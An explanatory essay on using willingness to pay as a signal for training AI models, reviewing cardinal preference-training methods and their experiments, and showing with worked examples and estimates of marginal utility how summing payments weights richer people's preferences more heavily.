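# Willingness to pay as a signal for aligning AI, and why it counts richer people more

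## What willingness to pay measures

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up to get something. Economists use it to measure how much people want things, including things nobody sells, such as cleaner air. US government agencies use it to weigh a regulation's benefits against its costs. Some researchers now propose using it to train AI models. A developer would find out how much people would pay for a model to answer one way instead of another, then train the model towards the answers they would pay more for. Companies that sell AI assistants already do a looser version of this when they build what customers buy.

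The trouble is that what a person would pay depends partly on how much she wants the thing and partly on how much money she has. A developer who adds up payments across people therefore gives richer people extra influence over the result. That extra influence is wealth weighting. It matters for alignment, which in this context means making a model's behaviour fit what people want or what is good for them. (Those two can come apart, since a user may want flattery that does her no good.)

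Economists use a number called utility to describe how well off a person is, or how fully she gets what she prefers. Nobody can observe it directly. In *Willingness to Pay*, a 2021 essay on cost-benefit analysis, the law professor Oren Bar-Gill argues that someone who cares about welfare has reason to look at willingness to pay (WTP) only as a stand-in for utility. He defines a person's WTP for a change as the sum whose loss would lower her utility by exactly as much as the change would raise it. If a better assistant would add as much to her utility each month as her last $30 of other spending, her WTP for it is $30 a month. Nobody can pay more than she has, so wealth caps WTP. Below the cap, WTP for the same gain in utility still rises with wealth.

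### Willingness to accept, and why it is higher

Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least money a person would take in exchange for giving up or losing something. The health economist Rotteveel and colleagues use WTP when people stand to gain something and WTA when they stand to lose it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2024) is less strict and uses "willingness to pay" for both in its guidelines for economic analyses.

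WTA is usually much higher than WTP, although someone who values a month with an assistant at $20 might be expected to pay up to $20 to get it and want about $20 to go without it. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) pooled studies that had measured both for the same good. Rotteveel and colleagues give the meta-analysis's overall ratio of WTA to WTP as 3.28.

Income effects explain part of the gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up. Suppose a person has $1,000 to live on this month, and dividing her money by any number would hurt her as much as multiplying it by that number would help. Having a certain medicine matters as much to her as halving or doubling her money. If she lacks the medicine, she will pay up to $500 for it. If she already has it, she will not give it up for less than $1,000. The medicine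 matters equally to her in both cases, but each dollar she would give up matters more to her than each dollar she would receive.

This explains large gaps only when the stakes are large. By the same rule, if she would pay $20 for an assistant, her WTA would be $20.41. A ratio above three for a cheap good needs another explanation, and the usual one is attachment to what one already has, which economists call the endowment effect. The most common theory of why it happens is loss aversion, the idea that a loss weighs more than an equal gain. If losses weigh twice as much, a person will want $40 to give up something that would otherwise be worth $20 to her, but will pay only $10 to get it, because handing over money is a loss too.

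Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, tested this on 4,000 US adults, with real money at stake. Each participant both bought and sold lottery tickets, so the researchers could compare each person's two prices. They found the usual gap, but little sign of the link the theory predicts, in which people who are more loss-averse in gambles have a bigger gap. Some other studies, one of them with students, did find this link. One alternative explanation they discuss is caution, where a person unsure what something is worth to her refuses to sell below the top of her range or pay above the bottom of it. That would fit Tunçel and Hammitt's finding that the gap shrinks when people have practice valuing the good in real markets. The gap also shrinks, but does not vanish, when the method rewards honest answers.

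Chapman and colleagues found that WTA and WTP for lottery tickets were at best weakly correlated across people, so knowing who demanded the most for a ticket gave almost no clue to who would pay the most for one. Lottery tickets are a special good, and the result may not carry over to software. If it does, a developer who asks users what they would pay for a new behaviour could end up serving different people from one who asks what compensation they would want for losing an old behaviour.

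The best-known figures on the value of AI assistants measure willingness to accept (WTA), not willingness to pay (WTP). In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked US users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for one month for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They chose WTA because the respondents already had access. In March 2026 the mean valuation was $124.50 and the median about $11.40, while 12% of respondents turned down even $500. The answers were hypothetical and came from an online sample. Higher income was only weakly associated with higher valuations, but this is limited evidence against wealth weighting in WTP. Bar-Gill notes that WTA should be less sensitive to wealth than WTP, since people don't need money to refuse an offer.

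### How developers train on preferences

Developers already collect a kind of non-monetary valuation from people when they train an assistant. In preference training, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those picks. In the usual formula, equal scores predict an even split, and a two-point lead predicts that people will pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers with a high average score across prompts, while keeping it close to the model it started from. Some methods combine the two training steps.

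When people pick the better of two answers, they give ordinal feedback, which records only which answer is better. Cardinal feedback also records how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate the difference with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and Model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two. A developer who counts wins would choose Model B, two to one. If avoiding the medical error is worth 100 and each improvement in spelling and style is worth 0.2, Model A is far ahead. Whitfill and Slocum get numbers like these by asking the people who compare the answers what they would pay for the better one.

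### One subscription, four quantities

Outside such experiments, a company has sales records and usage logs, which people often treat as WTP. Both differ greatly from WTP, as an ordinary $20-a-month subscription shows.

OpenAI chose that price, $20, after a short survey about WTP among its followers on Discord, a chat platform. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the survey in *Inside ChatGPT*, an interview with the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Turley as also saying that the team had debated a slightly higher price, that many other companies copied the $20, and that he still wonders how much money the choice cost the industry. Millions of people now pay a price based on a few enthusiasts' survey answers, whatever the plan is worth to each of them.

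Consider three invented customers of such a plan:

| Customer | Would pay for the plan | Pays | Hours of use a month | Cost of serving | Company earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $100 | $20 | 2 | $3 | $17 |
| Hobby programmer | $21 | $20 | 90 | $60 | –$40 |
| Student on the free version | $19 | $0 | 25 | $2 | –$2 |

The lawyer badly needs the tool to check a few contracts a month, while the programmer would cancel if the price went up by two dollars. Each pays $20, so an analyst with only the revenue data could not tell which of them the company should listen to. The analyst also could not distinguish the student, who is one dollar short of buying, from someone who would not want the plan at any price.

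What separates the lawyer from the programmer is consumer surplus. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks these valuations, defines it as the most a person would pay minus the actual price. The lawyer's surplus is $80 and the programmer's is $1. (A subscriber who gives up the plan also stops paying for it, so the lawyer, setting the WTA gap aside, would want $80 to go without, and not $100.)

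A market demand curve, as EPA describes it, shows how much consumers would buy at each price. A company that sells a plan only at $20 sees one point on that curve, so it knows how many people value the plan at $20 or more, but not how much more. Avinash Collis, one of the economists behind the chatbot survey, has shown figures from an earlier round of this work in which 42.1% of users would rather keep generative AI than take $20. The share was 28.4% at $55 and 12.2% at $400. Nearly three in ten of the people who would turn down $20 would therefore also turn down $400. These are WTA figures and probably overstate what the same people would pay, but they show how widely values can differ among people who would all pay the same price.

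Companies can detect some of the differences in what people would pay by selling more expensive plans. OpenAI has offered plans at $20, $100 and $200. But the more expensive plans mainly offer more usage, so the lawyer, who needs two hours a month, has no reason to upgrade, and her choice of plan doesn't show how much the tool is worth to her.

The total value to users far exceeds what they pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the surplus of US users at $172 billion a year in early 2026, while worldwide consumer revenue was about $14.2 billion in 2025. Even if the surplus is cut to a third to allow for willingness to accept exceeding willingness to pay, it is still about four times the revenue. By July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had raised its estimate to $183 billion. The number of users had grown since March, while the average valuation had fallen slightly.

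Usage is also a separate quantity, though it carries information about value. In the March survey, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that regular users had a median valuation $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users did, whereas having a paid subscription was associated with only $2.90 more. This comparison somewhat understates how much a subscription indicates, because each figure holds the other traits constant and people who pay presumably also use the tools more. Still, it suggests that a company would learn more about who values its assistant from how often people use it than from who subscribes. But usage can't reliably rank individuals by how much they value the assistant. The programmer in the table uses it 45 times as much as the lawyer and values it about a fifth as highly.

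The company's earnings are its revenue minus the cost of running the model, so heavy use lowers them under a flat monthly price. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, estimate for the research firm SemiAnalysis that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue and can take up over 40% of the computing power it uses to answer users. These are rough outside estimates. The Chinese technology writer 科技刀哥 (2026), in *OpenAI和Anthropic的订阅模式正在暴露出尖锐的成本压力*, reported earlier SemiAnalysis tests which found that individual subscribers become unprofitable at about 11.4% of the usage limit on OpenAI's $20 plan and about 20% on Anthropic's basic paid plan. By those figures, either company loses money on a subscriber who uses a quarter of the limit on these plans.

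A company guided by profit has a reason to serve users less if they are expensive to serve, even when their willingness to pay is high. For example, Tangermann (2026) reported in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* that Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run OpenClaw, a popular outside tool for AI agents, on their flat-price plans and began billing that use by the amount of text processed. Boris Cherny, who heads the company's coding product, explained that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns" of such tools. These users may well have valued the service more than most, but they also cost more to serve.

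Developers therefore have to answer two questions before using payments to align AI. The first is whether a payment shows what one person wants, since the price leaves out most of her valuation and the amount she names depends on whether she is asked to buy something or give it up. The second is whether developers are justified in adding one person's dollars to another's, since the student's $19 and the lawyer's $100 could come from equally strong wants and very different bank balances.

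## Training a model on what people would pay

A developer can ask a person what she would pay for the better of two answers, then compare that improvement with others she has priced. A score out of five would show something similar, but Whitfill and Slocum object that a score of five isn't necessarily worth five times a score of one. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, and people are used to thinking about money.

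Real payment also discourages exaggeration. Suppose a week with an assistant is worth $6 to a user. Under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, she names the most she would pay, and the seller then draws a price at random. She buys at that price if it is no higher than her number, and otherwise buys nothing. If she names $9 instead of $6, the only difference is that she must also buy at prices between $6 and $9, which are more than the week is worth to her. If she names $3, she loses the chance to buy at $4 or $5, so she does best by naming $6. People who give ratings lose no money by exaggerating, so a user who wants more influence can rate every answer she likes at 100 and all the others at 0.

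Hayek (1945) made the best-known argument for prices in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that nobody can plan an economy well from the centre, because the knowledge a planner would need never exists in one place. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship has empty space. Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and firms all over the world use less tin without needing to know why.

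An AI developer is in a similar position to the planner. Two users may ask the same question about a drug dose, one because her child is ill and the other out of curiosity, and the developer may be unable to tell them apart. The users know how much the answer matters to them, and the mother would pay more for a correct one.

But Hayek's argument applies to people who spend their own money on things they will use. Hired labellers who price answers to strangers' questions don't have the mother's knowledge. Hayek also wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot, and denied that their knowledge could reach a central authority as statistics. A developer who trains one model on everyone's prices is still a central authority working from statistics. Hayek's argument supports letting users choose among many models better than it supports training one model on willingness to pay (WTP).

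### What comparisons leave out

Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons alone cannot always identify the best model, however many a developer collects. Suppose Ana and Ben both ask an assistant about medicine doses and wedding toasts, and they agree completely about which answers are better. The developer can build either Model 1, which is better on doses, or Model 2, which is better on toasts. Ana prefers Model 1 because she looks after her sick father, while Ben prefers Model 2 because he writes speeches for a living.

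Suppose the developer is building a model for either Ana or Ben and has that person's comparisons, but doesn't know how much the person cares about each topic. Ana's comparisons would be identical to Ben's, because both pick the accurate dose and the funnier toast, so training would produce the same model for either of them. Model 1 would fail Ben, and Model 2 would fail Ana. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because the two would agree on all of them.

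The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often comparisons lead to the wrong model. The proof also matters only when the developer must trade one improvement against another. If a single model could be better on both doses and toasts, comparisons would be enough to find it. But such trade-offs seem to be common. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through an ordinary training run, the model improved on average but ended up worse than it started on 27% of them.

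Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often people choose an answer can be a poor measure of how much they value it, in response to developers who say the usual formula already infers strength of preference from these choices. People may pick a corrected spelling over a misspelling, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, almost every time, so the formula would treat the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, too few to show how often people prefer each answer. A reward model can make up for some of this by pooling similar pairs, but it would still treat the spelling and medical improvements as equally important.

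A few months earlier, *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion by comparing training to an election, with each prompt as a voter and each way of answering that the model has learned as a candidate. A way of answering that is never the best on any single prompt can still have the highest total value because it never does badly, but training on comparisons tends to eliminate it. Checking one's own work is probably one such way of answering. When Zhao and colleagues had a Gemini model compare pairs of correct solutions to reasoning problems, it mostly preferred the solution without backtracking. They also prove that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the trained model can be worse than the best available one by a factor that grows with the number of ways of answering.

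Zhao and colleagues accept that win rates can reveal the strength of preferences if labellers' mistakes follow a formula of the right kind and the developer knows the formula. But they show that comparisons fail again under a slightly different formula. They also cite a result from voting theory that adding a small amount of cardinal data to a large number of comparisons removes most of the loss. A developer might therefore need prices on only a small share of comparisons.

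### Fitting a model to prices

The change that Whitfill and Slocum make to preference training is small. For a prompt x, a labeller sees two answers, y and y′, and states w, the most she would pay to get y′ instead of y. The reward model gives each answer a score r. Training looks for the scores that make this quantity as small as possible when summed over all the labels:

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

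If the labeller would pay $5 for the better answer and the scores are 2 apart, the error is 3 and the penalty is 9. The penalty falls to zero when the scores are 5 apart. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers with a high average score, as usual. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data, and under assumptions that matter a great deal, this procedure always finds the most preferred model.

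Whitfill and Slocum also give a version that trains the assistant directly, called cardinal DPO (CDPO). It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that needs no separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by dividing its probability under the model being trained by its probability under the starting model, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a setting called β. CDPO uses these scores in the same squared error.

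With β at 0.1, the main setting, the target for a pair with a rescaled WTP of 0.5 is to raise the odds of the better answer against the worse one about 150-fold. For a pair with a rescaled WTP of 0.05, the target is only about 1.6-fold. Ordinary DPO has no such targets and starts out pushing equally hard on both pairs.

### Five labellers and 25,000 comparisons

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of this kind of work. The labellers priced the better answer in over 25,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. They reported that naming a price added roughly 6 to 10% to the time each comparison took. For some labels, they valued improvements relative to a reference improvement counted as 1, rather than in money.

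The labellers didn't pay anything themselves; they earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses that depended on how well their labels agreed. They therefore had no financial reason to report their own valuations and some reason to guess what the others would say. Agreement was about 67% on a small set of comparisons that several of them labelled. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan study this kind of problem for ordinary comparisons. In their model, labellers choose how much effort to make and whether to be honest.

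On held-out comparisons, a model trained with CDPO predicted WTP with 56% less squared error than a model trained with DPO. This shows that the prices aren't pure noise, but not much more, because a model trained on prices should predict them better than one trained without them.

To show that high prices go with important differences, Whitfill and Slocum give an example drawn at random from the comparisons with high prices. The prompt asks for some common data structures, which are ways of organising information in a program, and the labeller valued the better answer at 6.34. Their example of a low price, 0.13, is for a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family". In the high-priced example, the rejected answer reads, in full, "#NAME?". Spreadsheet programs display this message when they can't interpret a formula, so a spreadsheet probably overwrote the original answer. The labeller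 was right to prefer the real answer, but the 6.34 measures the value of repairing a damaged file. One example can't show how many others there are, but it is a reason to look more closely at the data, because the squared error gives the largest prices the most influence, so mistakes of this kind would do the most harm there.

### Stated prices and real ones

People tend to name higher sums when they know they won't have to pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum explain that charging people is difficult with language models, and argue that stated and real values don't differ very much. They cite *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), which pooled 28 studies that had measured both and found a median ratio of stated to real value of 1.35. The distribution had a long upper tail, so in some cases people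 overstated by far more. A larger meta-analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, used 462 observations from 87 studies and found that people overstated by a factor of about two.

Exaggerated prices do harm when people exaggerate some more than others. If everyone doubled every price, every improvement would keep its value relative to the others. But suppose a labeller says she would pay $50 for a medical correction and $2 for a better layout, when she would really pay $10 and $2. The correction then looks 25 times as important as the layout instead of five times. The long tail of large exaggerations that Murphy and colleagues found is therefore more worrying for training than the median, and squaring the errors makes the problem worse.

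### Three experiments

In their first experiment, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could judge each model as a whole. She compared and priced the models' answers to each prompt, then said which model she preferred overall. DPO and CDPO each used her labels for each prompt to choose a mixture of the two models, and a method succeeded if it gave more weight to the model she preferred. In effect, the experiment tested whether adding up a person's prices predicts her overall judgement better than counting the prompts each model won.

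CDPO chose the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16. Both count as right when the labeller likes the models equally, which apparently happened in 12 of these cases. Of the other 36, CDPO got 32 right and DPO 4. Whitfill and Slocum had tried several versions of the set-up in a pilot and expanded one that looked promising, so the true advantage may be somewhat smaller. This is still their best evidence, because the person who named the prices also judged the result.

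The second experiment used a reward model instead of people to score every answer. DPO used only which answer scored higher, while CDPO also used the difference in scores. The CDPO model's average score was about 50% higher, and it scored better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO model did after more than 14,000. But the labels had no errors, and the same reward model was used to test the results. The experiment therefore shows how much perfect prices would help, and five people's guesses may help a good deal less.

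The third experiment used the real labels to train a small open model. CDPO barely improved plain accuracy, which is how often the trained model favoured the answer that the labeller preferred. It scored 51.6% against DPO's 51.1%, where chance is 50%. Whitfill and Slocum then weighted each comparison by WTP, so that a $10 comparison counted ten times as much as a $1 comparison, and CDPO's lead grew, with 56.7% against DPO's 52.8%. CDPO trains for this weighted accuracy, so a separate rating of importance is a better check. When they weighted comparisons by how important Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated each difference, CDPO scored 49.0% and DPO 46.0%. CDPO also did slightly better than DPO where Claude judged that the answers differed in substance, and much worse where they differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). This fits the idea that training on WTP leads a model to learn more about substance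 and less about style.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's, the CDPO model won 5.9% of the time and the DPO model 3.8%. The relative gain is large, but both models almost always lost. They scored about the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The results also depend heavily on β:

| β | Plain accuracy, DPO | Plain accuracy, CDPO | Weighted by WTP, DPO | Weighted by WTP, CDPO |
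|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

CDPO is never behind, but its lead in plain accuracy ranges from zero to 15 points, and at the highest setting both methods do worse than chance. Whitfill and Slocum say they chose 0.1 over 0.01 because it improved performance, yet by these measures CDPO did far better at 0.01. They give no margins of error for this experiment, so it is hard to say how much better CDPO is when the labels come from people.

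### Strength without money

The impossibility proof shows that developers need some cardinal feedback, but it doesn't have to be in dollars. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers how strong a preference is from signals such as how long a person takes to choose. It uses these signals only to rank comparisons within small groups where the signals are likely to mean the same thing, and labellers don't have to do anything extra. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model on graded labels, and the model also learns how far apart two answers must be for people to move from one grade to the next. On new comparisons, its predictions were within one grade of the label about 85% of the time.

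*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares what people would pay for a model with how they rate it. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a model without knowing which was which. They rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and bid between $0 and $10 for a week's subscription to each version. The bids were hypothetical and followed the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. A participant's highest bid and highest rating went to the same version 72.3% of the time.

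Ratings and bids agreed even more closely on average. Participants rated a version trained on their own past preferences 5.8 points above the standard model and bid $0.43 more for it. They rated a version trained on everyone's pooled preferences 4.3 points higher than the standard model and bid $0.33 more. They rated a version that only had a description of the user in its instructions 3.6 points lower and bid $0.22 less. In all three cases a rating point corresponded to between six and eight cents, so the researchers learned little from the bids that they had not already learned from the ratings.

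If ratings work about as well as bids, a developer can learn how strongly people feel without giving richer people more influence. People may use the rating scale differently, however, so one person's 80 may be another's 60. The evidence is also limited. The participants judged whole conversations, and bids may have a bigger advantage when some answers matter far more than others, as in the example with the dangerous medical error. The bids also involved no real money, so participants lacked the financial incentive that is supposed to keep people honest.

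### Whose dollars the method adds up

The proof that training on WTP finds the best model assumes quasi-linear utility, meaning that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much money she has. This is nearly true for one person and small sums, since paying $5 leaves most people about as rich as before. It fails when the stakes are high, which distorts prices most for the errors a developer would most want to avoid. Someone who has already offered half her money for a medicine finds each further dollar harder to give up, so her price understates how much more the medicine matters to her than a better-written email.

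Whitfill and Slocum also say in a footnote that they are trying to satisfy a single preference, the developer's, rather than combine the preferences of different people. Under this assumption, the problem of wealth does not arise in the theorem. If the developer were richer and offered ten times as much for every improvement, every score would be ten times as large, and the same model would still have the highest average.

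The assumption is doubtful even in Whitfill and Slocum's own dataset, because five people supplied the prices. They divide each labeller's values by the spread of those values to put all five on a common scale, but the theorem justifies this only if all five want the same things to the same relative degree.

This assumption fails with real users. Suppose a lawyer would pay $10 for a better answer about a contract, and a student would pay $1 for a better explanation of her coursework, which matters just as much to her. Training would aim for a gap of 10 between the scores of the two contract answers and a gap of 1 between the scores of the two explanations. If it could not improve both, it would improve the contract answer. Now suppose both people price the same pair of answers, and the lawyer offers $10 for one while the student offers $1 for the other. Training minimises squared error, so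 it would aim for the average, which puts the lawyer's preferred answer ahead by 4.5. If each person had only said which answer they preferred, the two answers would have tied. The procedure still finds the model that users would pay the most for in total, but whether that is the best model now depends on why the lawyer offers more.

Returning to comparisons would remove the dollars but would not solve the problem of combining the preferences of users who want different things. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how far a model trained on such users' comparisons can fall short of the highest average utility. They prove that some loss is unavoidable if each user makes a single comparison. The possible loss grows as people's choices become more consistent, because a person with a slight preference then chooses the same way as a person with a strong one. Averaging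 utility requires putting different people on one scale, so they assume that everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1. A developer who uses raw WTP also puts people on one scale, with the dollar as the unit.

A developer can also set people's weights openly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons, 20% in the main tests, and has an AI guess the rest. The paper's method lets the developer decide how much extra weight to give to a chosen group and to people whose preferences the AI guesses badly. Training on WTP also gives people different weights, but nobody chooses them.

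OpenAI has already used WTP summed over many people to test models, though not to train them. In *LifeVal*, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of everyday tasks such as managing money and finding childcare. They asked Americans to imagine a perfect digital assistant and state the most they would have paid in 2025 for its help with various activities. Of the 3,837 people who completed the survey, they kept the 1,826 who passed every check of attention and understanding. They lowered any answer above the 95th percentile to that level, then averaged the answers for each activity. They set each activity's target number of test tasks in proportion to its average.

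The averages add up to about $6,400 per person a year, or $1.7 trillion for the country. That is about four times the mean of $1,500 a year that the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for existing chatbots, even though that survey measured willingness to accept, which tends to be higher than willingness to pay. A perfect assistant would be worth more than today's chatbots, but the method probably also inflated the total. Each respondent priced at most 30 activities, while the researchers added up averages for 148, so nobody had to fit the whole sum into a budget. Yang and colleagues call the estimates only a proxy for value.

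The mix of tasks depends only on each activity's share of the total. The researchers recruited people to match the US income distribution. Capping the highest answers limits the influence of anyone who is very rich or exaggerates wildly, but the researchers then averaged the dollars without adjusting for income. Below the cap, a respondent who would pay $500 for help with her finances counts as much as ten who would each pay $50 for help using social services.

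## Why sums of money count richer people more

How much extra influence a richer person gets depends on how fast the value of a dollar falls as people have more of them. Bar-Gill writes his definition of WTP as an equation that shows this. Let w be the money a person has, v(w) the utility she gets from spending it, and Δu the utility she would gain from some improvement to a model. Her WTP is the sum m that solves

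v(w) − v(w − m) = Δu

The left side is the utility she would lose by paying. If m is small compared with w, each dollar she hands over costs her about the same amount of utility. That amount is v′(w), the marginal utility of money, or how much one more dollar adds to her wellbeing. Paying m dollars then costs her about m × v′(w), and so

m ≈ Δu / v′(w)

A person will pay more for an improvement if it matters more to her or if a dollar matters less to her. Economists usually assume that a dollar matters less to people who have more money.

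Putting numbers on this requires a formula for v. A common choice, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, is the natural logarithm. With this formula, 10% more money adds the same utility whatever a person starts with. The marginal utility of money is then 1/w, and WTP for a small utility gain Δu is about w × Δu. For a utility gain of 0.001, someone with $20,000 would pay about $20 and someone with $200,000 would pay about $200, even though they want the improvement equally.

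For large gains the approximation fails, because nobody can pay more than she has. The exact sum under logarithmic utility is

m = w(1 − e^(−Δu))

which gets close to w as the gain grows but never passes it. Suppose a correct answer about a medicine would raise the utility of someone with $20,000 by 3. She would pay $19,004 for it. Someone with $200,000 would pay slightly more, $19,033, for a convenience that raises his utility by only 0.1. The developer would receive less money for a gain 30 times as large.

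Bar-Gill adds in a footnote that the real ceiling is lower, since people have to cover food and housing first. If those cost everyone $18,000, the person with $20,000 could pay at most $2,000 and the person with $200,000 at most $182,000. The richer person has ten times as much money but can pay 91 times as much. Wealth therefore distorts willingness to pay most when the stakes are high.

### Two improvements to one model

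Suppose a developer can afford only one of two improvements to a model that all its users share. Improvement A would help 100 people who have $200,000 each, and improvement B would help 400 people who have $20,000 each. Suppose also that each person's utility is logarithmic in wealth.

| | Improvement A | Improvement B |
|---|---|---|
| People who gain | 100 | 400 |
| Money each person has | $200,000 | $20,000 |
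| Utility gain for each person | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| WTP of each person | $199.90 | $39.96 |
| Total WTP | $19,990 | $15,984 |
| Total utility gain | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A developer who adds up payments would choose A, whose total is 25% higher. Yet B would produce eight times as much utility, because it helps four times as many people and each of them twice as much. B would also win a simple vote by 400 to 100.

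Logarithmic utility belongs to a family of formulas in which the marginal utility of money is proportional to w^(−η). Here η (eta) is roughly the percentage by which marginal utility falls when a person's money rises by 1%. It is 0 under quasi-linear utility, where marginal utility never falls, and 1 under logarithmic utility. WTP for a small gain is proportional to Δu × w^η, so adding up WTP weights each person's gain in proportion to w^η. A person with ten times as much money gets 10 times the weight when η is 1, about 32 times when it is 1.5 and 100 times when it is 2.

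How η affects the comparison depends on whether the gains or the payments stay fixed. If the gains stay at 0.001 and 0.002 per person, a higher η raises what A's users would pay relative to B's users, and A's users would pay more in total whenever η is above about 0.9. But a developer sees the payments and has to infer the gains. If the payments stay at $19,990 and $15,984, a higher η means that the richer group's money represents less utility, and B does more good whenever η is above about 0.1.

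| η | Total WTP for A, if the gains stay fixed | B's total utility gain as a multiple of A's, if the payments stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | $6,300 | 2.5 |
| 1 | $20,000 | 8 |
| 1.25 | $35,600 | 14 |
| 1.5 | $63,200 | 25 |
| 2 | $200,000 | 80 |

(The middle column holds the value of a dollar constant for someone with $20,000, so total WTP for B is about $16,000 in every row.)

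With these payments, the exact value of η affects how much better B is, but hardly affects whether it is better. If A's users instead offered 20 times as much in total as B's users, B would do more good only if η was above 1.3, and published estimates lie on both sides of that.

### How fast the value of a dollar falls

Some researchers estimate η by asking people how happy they are. *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) used six large surveys, which together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, to measure how much reported happiness rose with income and how quickly that rise slowed as income grew. The six surveys gave similar values of η, from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26.

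Other researchers infer η from what people and governments do. Groom and Maddison (2019), in *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK*, used four methods of this kind. One starts from the assumption that a government sets income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. Under logarithmic utility, losing 20% of her income costs everyone the same, so equal sacrifice would mean a flat tax. If the tax takes a larger share from richer people, and the sacrifice is still equal, a dollar must matter to them even less than logarithmic utility implies. The formula is

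η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

For someone who pays 20% of her income in tax and 30% on her next dollar, it gives an η of 1.6.

Groom and Maddison also used data on saving and insurance. If η is high, people gain little from extra spending in a year when they already spend a lot, so they try to keep their spending steady and respond little to interest rates. They also suffer more from a large loss than they benefit from an equal windfall, so they will pay more for insurance. The central estimate of η across the methods was 1.5, and the confidence interval excluded 1, the value in the UK government's official guidance.

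The newest review of this evidence is Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which the UK Treasury commissioned for the Green Book, its guide to assessing public spending. It brings together estimates from several methods:

| Evidence | η |
|---|---|
| Current UK income tax | 1.515 |
| UK income tax, 1949–2010 | about 1.57 |
| UK saving and interest rates | 1.584 |
| UK insurance | 2.19 |
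| Life satisfaction in a British survey | 1.32 |
| Pooled UK estimate | 1.53 |
| Earlier survey of economists | mean 1.35, median 1 |
| The review's own survey | median 1, or 1.4 among experts |

Freeman and Groom recommended an η of 1.25, below the pooled figure of 1.53 from Groom's earlier work. They gave saving and insurance less weight because those are private choices, which need not match how a society should value gains to different people. They call the number a deliberate calibration, not the result of any one method. At this value, an extra pound does 42% as much good for someone twice as rich.

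These estimates are for income or consumption. Wealth is more unequal than either, so a developer who put users' wealth into the formula with the same η would probably exaggerate the weighting. In the example, it is safer to treat the $200,000 and $20,000 as yearly incomes.

Estimating η from choices also has a deeper problem. Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that choices show only which outcome a person prefers, not by how much. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting $40,000 for sure and a coin toss that pays either $20,000 or $80,000. The usual interpretation is that going from $20,000 to $40,000 helps her as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000, so η is 1. But she would make the same choice if every dollar added the same amount to her wellbeing and she just disliked risk.

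Hammitt raises the same objection to data on saving, since people may simply like to spend steadily. Tax schedules are also hard to interpret, because a government may tax richer people more heavily out of special concern for people who are worse off. Happiness surveys avoid these problems, but they work only if each step on the scale is the same size and means the same thing for everyone. The legal scholar Matthew Adler and the philosopher John Broome defend the use of gambles by assuming that people are neutral towards risks to their wellbeing. If so, a dislike of risking money shows that its marginal utility falls. Hammitt replies that no choice can confirm the assumption, and concludes that people have to set the weights by judgement.

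The judgement is fairly easy in the example. Given the payments of $19,990 and $15,984, A does more good only if an extra dollar does at least 80% as much good for someone with $200,000 as for someone with $20,000. Few people would believe that, whatever they thought of the estimates of η.

### Comparing one person with another

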